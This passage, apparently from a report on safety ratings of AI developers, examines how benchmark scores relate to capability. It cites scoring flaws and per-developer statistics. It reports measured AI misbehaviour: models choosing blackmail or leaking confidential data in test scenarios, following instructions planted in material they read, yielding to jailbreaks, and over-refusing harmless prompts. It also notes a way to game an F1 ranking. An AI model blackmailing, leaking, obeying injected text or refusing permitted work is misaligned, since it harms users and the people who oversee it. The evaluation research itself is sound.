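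In image recognition, some networks have had good adjusted scores but worse absolute results. Taori and colleagues tested networks trained to resist deliberate distortions on sets of nearly identical video frames, counting each network's worst answer in each set. The networks' adjusted score, called effective robustness, averaged +6.7 points. But the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on this test than ResNet-50 without the special training. Taori and colleagues therefore argue that a useful technique has to improve both effective robustness and accuracy on the shifted images. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) likewise notes that an effectively robust model can still have low accuracy on shifted data compared with other models.

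Raw and adjusted scores are useful for different purposes. A company choosing between the two models on test 2 should look at the raw scores, as should a regulator deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. The adjusted scores are more useful for judging whether A is more careful than its competitors. On test 1, A's 11-point lead is a reason to use its model but poor evidence that A worked harder on safety.

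This reply justifies reporting both numbers, but it doesn't address A's choice to build the stronger model. Whether to build such a model may be the most important safety decision a developer makes, and the adjusted score leaves it out. A company that held back a dangerous model and released a weaker one would get no credit for it. People who judge developers have to consider such decisions separately.

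Raw scores don't measure absolute risk either, because they record how often a model fails on a test, not how many people use the model or how much harm each failure does. A stronger model may fail less often but do more damage when it fails. Ren and colleagues similarly argue that greater capability can make models both more truthful and more useful for building weapons, so overall risk may not fall. A developer could therefore raise its raw score on a test like test 1 by releasing a stronger model that increases the danger to the public.

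## Comparisons of developers with capability taken into account

Hardly anyone has compared developers on safety after adjusting for capability. Wang and colleagues did so in July 2026, in the audit of agent-safety benchmarks that supplied several of the correlations above, but their main question was whether a programmer choosing a model could use one safety benchmark in place of another. The best-known public ratings of AI companies don't adjust for capability.

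### Four benchmarks and their scoring flaws

Wang and colleagues ran 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 or 2025, on four benchmarks using each benchmark's official code. R-Judge tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions, and AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. All 22 models have results on InjecAgent, but some couldn't complete the other tests, so there are results for 21 models on R-Judge, 19 on AgentHarm and five on AgentDojo.

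Each model answered the same 500 questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and the same 198 from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A model's capabilities score was the average of its two standardised results.

R-Judge's official score, called F1, can reward a model for suspecting everything. It combines precision, the share of the records labelled unsafe that really are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

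F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

R-Judge has 571 records, of which 301 are unsafe. A program that labels every record unsafe has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.527 and an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models had lower F1 scores, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini labeled 97% of the safe records correctly, more than any other model, but its F1 was only 0.702. A developer could move up an F1 ranking by making its model label more records unsafe, without improving the model's judgment. Balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on safe and unsafe records, avoids this problem because a program that labels everything unsafe scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

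AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe. To see how much this matters, Wang and colleagues had a Gemini model judge how often each agent refused. The refusal rates correlated with the official safety scores at 0.69, so a ranking by refusals would be similar but by no means identical.

A less obvious flaw in InjecAgent is that a weak model's score can depend heavily on how unusable replies are counted. The scoring program can detect whether an attack worked only if the agent replies in a set format, and the share of usable replies ranged from 38.7% to 100%. Stronger models tended to give more usable replies, with a correlation of 0.55. Llama-3.1-8B gave 116 usable replies out of 300 and resisted the attack in 31.9% of those. Its score rises to 73.7% if the other 184 replies all count as safe and falls to 12.3% if they all count as successful attacks. All of o3-mini's replies were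 usable, so its score is 87.3% under either rule.

Correlations between benchmarks were also unreliable when few models were compared. R-Judge and AgentHarm appeared to trade off among seven models, but the trade-off vanished among 18. Such a result was not unusual. When Wang and colleagues drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even with all 18, leaving out one developer's models could move the correlation from +0.02 to as low as −0.22 or as high as +0.39.

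### Capability and three further tests

Wang and colleagues also ran three tests outside the four benchmarks. The first measures ordinary competence with 40 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. The second puts the model in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak confidential information, and records 100 decisions. The third presents 50 forbidden requests, each inside three published jailbreak prompts.

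Of the original 22 models, 21 had a capabilities score. The researchers later added 20 models to these 21, for a total of 41 from 12 developers, and repeated the two safety tests. The blackmail results omit one new model because its replies were cut short. The table gives the rank correlations with capability.

| Test | First panel | Larger panel |
|---|---|---|
| Completing customer-service tasks | +0.60 | Not repeated |
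| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 | +0.34 |

In the first panel, stronger models were better at the job and, if anything, more likely to blackmail or leak. The difference between the two correlations is more certain than either safety correlation alone. On the 20 models with both results, the correlations differed by 1.00, with a 95% interval of 0.49 to 1.48. The interval for the correlation of −0.44 runs from −0.85 to +0.09, so capability and blackmail may have been unrelated. If they were related, weaker models may have blackmailed less because they failed to notice that it was an option.

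The shift between panels matters to anyone who wants to subtract the effect of capability. Among the 19 added models with usable results on blackmail and leaks, the correlation was +0.07. An analyst who fitted a trend to the first panel would make a large allowance for strong models, while one who fitted it to the added models would make almost none. Wang and colleagues predicted a weaker correlation before the last round of testing and found one, but the 95% intervals for the change from −0.44 to −0.16 and for the change on jailbreaks both include zero. The newer models may behave differently, or the first panel's result may have been due to chance.

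### How much safety differed between developers

For the comparison of developers, Wang and colleagues used the seven that had at least three models each, 33 models in all. They ranked the models on safety and on capability, subtracted from each safety rank what capability predicted, and asked whether the remainders differed more between developers than among models from the same developer. Their measure, ε² (epsilon squared), comes from the Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares groups by rank. The usual formula, with a correction for the number of models and groups, is

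ε² = (H − k + 1) / (n − k)

where n is the number of models, k is the number of developers, and H is a statistic that grows as the developers' ranks separate. If it made no difference who built a model, H would average k − 1 and ε² would average zero. If each developer's models all sat together in the ranking, ε² would be close to 1 in a large panel.

Suppose two developers have three models each. If one developer's models take ranks 1, 2 and 3 and the other's take 4, 5 and 6, H is 3.86 and ε² is 0.71, the highest possible value with so few models. If the ranks are 1, 4 and 5 against 2, 3 and 6, H is 0.05 and ε² is −0.24. A negative value means the developers differ less than they usually would by chance.

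In the real data, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the leftover variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks (ε² = 0.34) and more than half in resisting jailbreaks (ε² = 0.57). The result did not depend on any one developer. When each was left out in turn, ε² ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 on the first test and from 0.41 to 0.69 on the second. Without Anthropic's models, which had nearly perfect scores, the values were still 0.27 and 0.54.

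These effects are large compared with that of capability. In the larger panel, capability accounts for about 3% of the variance in ranks on blackmail and leaks and 12% on jailbreaks, based on the squared correlations. For these models and tests, a model's developer predicted its safety better than its capabilities score did.

Three individual models with almost the same capabilities score, about 0.8, also differed widely in behavior. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of its decisions, xAI's Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. The standard error for a single model on this test was at most five percentage points, so random variation between decisions can't account for the gaps. However, the models may differ more in capability than their scores suggest. By the developers' own figures, o3-mini scored 77.2% on GPQA and DeepSeek-V3 scored 59.1%.

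Wang and colleagues also calculated the correlation between capability and safety separately for each developer with at least four models:

| Developer | Models | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
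| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Weighted average | | −0.14 | +0.26 |

The averages are fairly close to zero, but the individual figures fall on both sides of it. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the stronger models were safer on both tests. At Mistral, the safety ranking on blackmail and leaks was the exact reverse of the capability ranking. But four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a perfect reversal would occur by chance one time in 24, and the table has several groups that small.

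If the scatter is real, it undermines the usual adjustment, which assumes that capability affects every developer's models equally. One possible explanation is that Anthropic and OpenAI did more safety work on each new generation, so their more capable models were also trained more carefully. Subtracting a common trend would then remove some of the credit for that work.

Wang and colleagues describe ε² as a summary of only the models they tested. They do not test its significance or claim that the developer's identity caused the differences. They ran each model only once on each test, and they planned the later stages after seeing the earlier results. Their capabilities score leaves out skill as an agent, so differences in that skill could also explain part of the result.

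### How public ratings treat capability

The five public ratings in the table are simpler, and none of them subtracts the part of a safety score that capability predicts. They differ mainly in whether they show readers how capable the models are.

| Rating | What it reports on safety | Treatment of capability |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | An average of five tests | Ignored |
| Future of Life Institute | Expert grades on 37 indicators | Ignored |
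| Gray Swan | A failure rate for each test | Not adjusted for, though some charts may show it |
| Center for AI Safety | An average of six tests of risky behaviour | Shown on separate leaderboards |
| Artificial Analysis | A balance of refusals and helpful answers | Plotted against safety |

Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) is the oldest of these comparisons and covered 24 models at its launch in November 2024. It argues that capability results were fairly standardised across the industry while safety results were not. Running the same five tests on every model solved that problem, but it did not remove the effect of capability from the scores.

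The results fed into the Future of Life Institute's grades for companies. A sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists the HELM results that its experts received for the index's previous edition:

| Model | Average | HarmBench | Range on the other four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
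| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.95 to 0.98 |
| Grok-4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.92 to 0.97 |

The sheet has no column for capability. Its average depends mainly on HarmBench, the test of refusing harmful requests, which accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between GPT-5 and Grok-4. Another of the five scores is accuracy on the BBQ bias test, which largely measures reading. HELM Safety also uses an easy form of HarmBench. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, this version gives each request to the model directly, whereas the original disguises the requests using 16 methods of attack. The page now covers 81 models and marks this version as saturated, so the test that separated the companies in 2025 can now do little to distinguish the best ones.

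The newest edition of the index, from July 2026, still uses HELM Safety. Its Current Harms category includes HELM Safety, a second Stanford benchmark (HELM AIR), TrustLLM, the Center for AI Safety's tests, and five other indicators on matters such as watermarking, user privacy and military use. Anthropic got a B− for Current Harms, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a C−, Meta and DeepSeek a D−, and xAI and Mistral an F.

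None of the index's 37 indicators measures general capability. Seven experts grade the companies against absolute standards and each decide how much weight to give each indicator. An expert could take model capability into account, but the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone did.

Capability confounds the index as a whole less than it confounds the benchmarks within it. The other 33 indicators cover what companies do and disclose, such as whether they let outsiders test a model before release or protect employees who report problems. These practices are more direct evidence of effort than a test score, although a rich company can more easily afford the staff to carry them out.

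The Center for AI Safety tests models itself and publishes the results on a dashboard with separate leaderboards for text capability, vision capability and risk. Its Risk Index runs from 0 to 100, with lower scores for safer models. Readers have to work out for themselves how much a model's capability explains its risk score.

Gray Swan's tracker publishes raw failure rates from 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. In November 2026, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 2.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and 1.4% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of the site's charts probably include Artificial Analysis scores, since its licence notice mentions them as third-party data, but the failure rates are not adjusted for capability.

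News coverage can leave out the context a rating provides. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large safety differences between models on the tracker, with open-weight models faring worst. Open-weight models also tend to be less capable. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the best of them 12 points behind the best closed model on its Intelligence Index, a measure of general capability. A safety gap between open and closed models could therefore come partly from capability, which may raise or lower scores depending on the test.

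Artificial Analysis does the most to show the problem. Its Safety Index, launched in December 2026 with 56 models, includes separate charts of safety and refusal rate against its Intelligence Index. The Intelligence Index also suits this purpose better than MMLU and GPQA, because it gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and many of its tasks require a model to act as an agent. A small drawback is that 5% of the index rewards models for not making up answers. Many people would call that a safety property, so adjusting for the whole index would remove a little of what an analyst was trying to measure.

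At least one commercial rating adds capability to the score instead of adjusting for it. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* list a security score out of 100, a performance percentage and a combined score, which for seven of the top ten models equals 60% of the security score plus 40% of the performance score. GPT-5.4 has a security score of 93.21 and performance of 18.2%, for a combined score of 0.63. Claude Opus 5.5 has a slightly lower security score, 92.00, but its performance of 57.6% raises its combined score to 0.78. The combined score may suit a customer who wants a model that is both secure and useful, but it is a worse guide to safety effort than the security score alone, because it directly rewards developers for capability.

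### Pairs of models with nearly equal capability

Readers can roughly adjust for capability by comparing models of about the same strength. On Artificial Analysis's October 2026 Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57, so general capability is unlikely to explain much of any safety gap between them. Google's best model in that ranking, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 50, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, so comparing their flagship models with Gemini 4 Argon or Kimi K3.1 Pro would not control for capability.

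F5 Labs' figures allow one current comparison between developers at similar capability. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna score 40.2% and 38.1% on performance, and 92.31 and 89.15 on security. But both models are in the top ten for security, so the gap between their security scores was bound to be small. The performance figures may well come from the index that Artificial Analysis reports, since F5 Labs' figure for Claude Opus 5.5 rounds to the same 58.

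The gaps are wider in the audit's results. The pairs below are a new comparison based on the table Wang and colleagues published; they did not match the models themselves. The table's GPQA scores are the ones developers reported. On both safety tests, 1 is the safest possible score.

| Pair | GPQA | AgentHarm | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3-Haiku (Anthropic) and Mixtral-8x22B (Mistral) | 33.3% and 33.2% | 0.81 and 0.24 | 0.77 and 0.78 |
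| Nova-Lite (Amazon) and GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 42.0% and 40.2% | 0.76 and 0.31 | 0.88 and 0.89 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B (Alibaba) and Llama-3.3-70B (Meta) | 49.1% and 50.0% | 0.60 and 0.39 | 0.92 and 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B (both Meta) | 46.7% and 50.0% | 0.78 and 0.39 | 0.35 and 0.31 |

Claude-3-Haiku and Mixtral are virtually equal in science knowledge, yet they are 57 points apart on AgentHarm. They are level on InjecAgent, where Nova-Lite and GPT-4o-mini are also level with each other. The steps Anthropic and Amazon took to keep their agents from carrying out harmful requests don't seem to have made those agents better at ignoring planted instructions. A claim that one developer's model is safer than another's therefore needs to name the test, even when the models are equally capable.

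Haiku's lead on AgentHarm may also be partly due to blanket caution. Wang and colleagues ran XSTest, the paired test of refusals, on their models and found that Haiku refused 60% of the harmless prompts. OpenAI's o3-mini refused 30%, and no other model refused more than 15%. Across the panel, though, refusing harmless prompts was not associated with AgentHarm safety after adjustment for capability, so such caution doesn't explain the AgentHarm ranking in general.

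The last pair is the most troublesome for judging developers, because Meta built both models. Llama-3.3-70B is a later version of the same size, and its AgentHarm safety score is half that of Llama-3.1-70B. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B scores between them, so Alibaba looks safer than Meta only if the comparison uses the newer Llama. Meta may have changed its safety training between the two versions. The newer model may also just be better at completing the tasks it starts, which would lower its AgentHarm safety score but hardly change its GPQA score.

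Gray Swan's figures on cheating, given earlier, have a similar pattern. Google's two Gemini 4 models differ more from each other than the better one differs from either of OpenAI's models. A ranking of developers based on one model each can depend a lot on which model the ranker picks.

### Other causes of a gap between developers

Even a gap that persists across many models at equal capability could have causes other than effort. A developer usually reuses its training recipe, with changes, from one model to the next. If an early choice happened to make its models refuse more, all the later ones may refuse more too, and five safe models would then reflect a single decision, which may have been lucky. If models from the same developer are as similar as an ε² of 0.57 implies, the audit's 33 models provide about as much information about the average model as 11 independent ones would.

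Shared training data can have the same effect. A company's models learn from much the same text, which may happen to contain more or fewer examples of refusals, threats or malicious code than other companies' data. Models trained on a competitor's answers may also pick up some of the competitor's caution without any safety work by their own developer.

AI graders could also favour models from their own developer. OpenAI models graded both the AgentHarm tasks and the jailbreak test in the audit, and OpenAI's models were among those that did best on jailbreaks. But when Wang and colleagues had a Gemini model regrade the jailbreak responses, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.98, so any such bias probably had little effect on the ranking.

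Filters outside the model are a bigger concern. When no harmful answer comes back, an outside tester may not be able to tell whether the model refused or a separate program blocked the request. Scale Labs notes that some providers' safety filters block prompts in FORTRESS, a test of dangerous requests. FORTRESS is also one of the five parts of the Artificial Analysis index, which tests closed models with such filters in place but open-weight models without them.

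A filter is also a form of safety effort, and often a very effective one. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested how much it would cost an attacker to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that this cost under $300 each for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use. Checking developers against such a list shows whether they have adopted known protections, which a score for the model alone can't show.

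However, when a company other than the developer hosts an open-weight model, the host decides what to block, so the developer may not deserve credit for the filter. Wang and colleagues accessed the models in their larger panel through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to various hosts, and did not specify which host should answer. Some of the differences they found between developers could therefore have come from the hosts.
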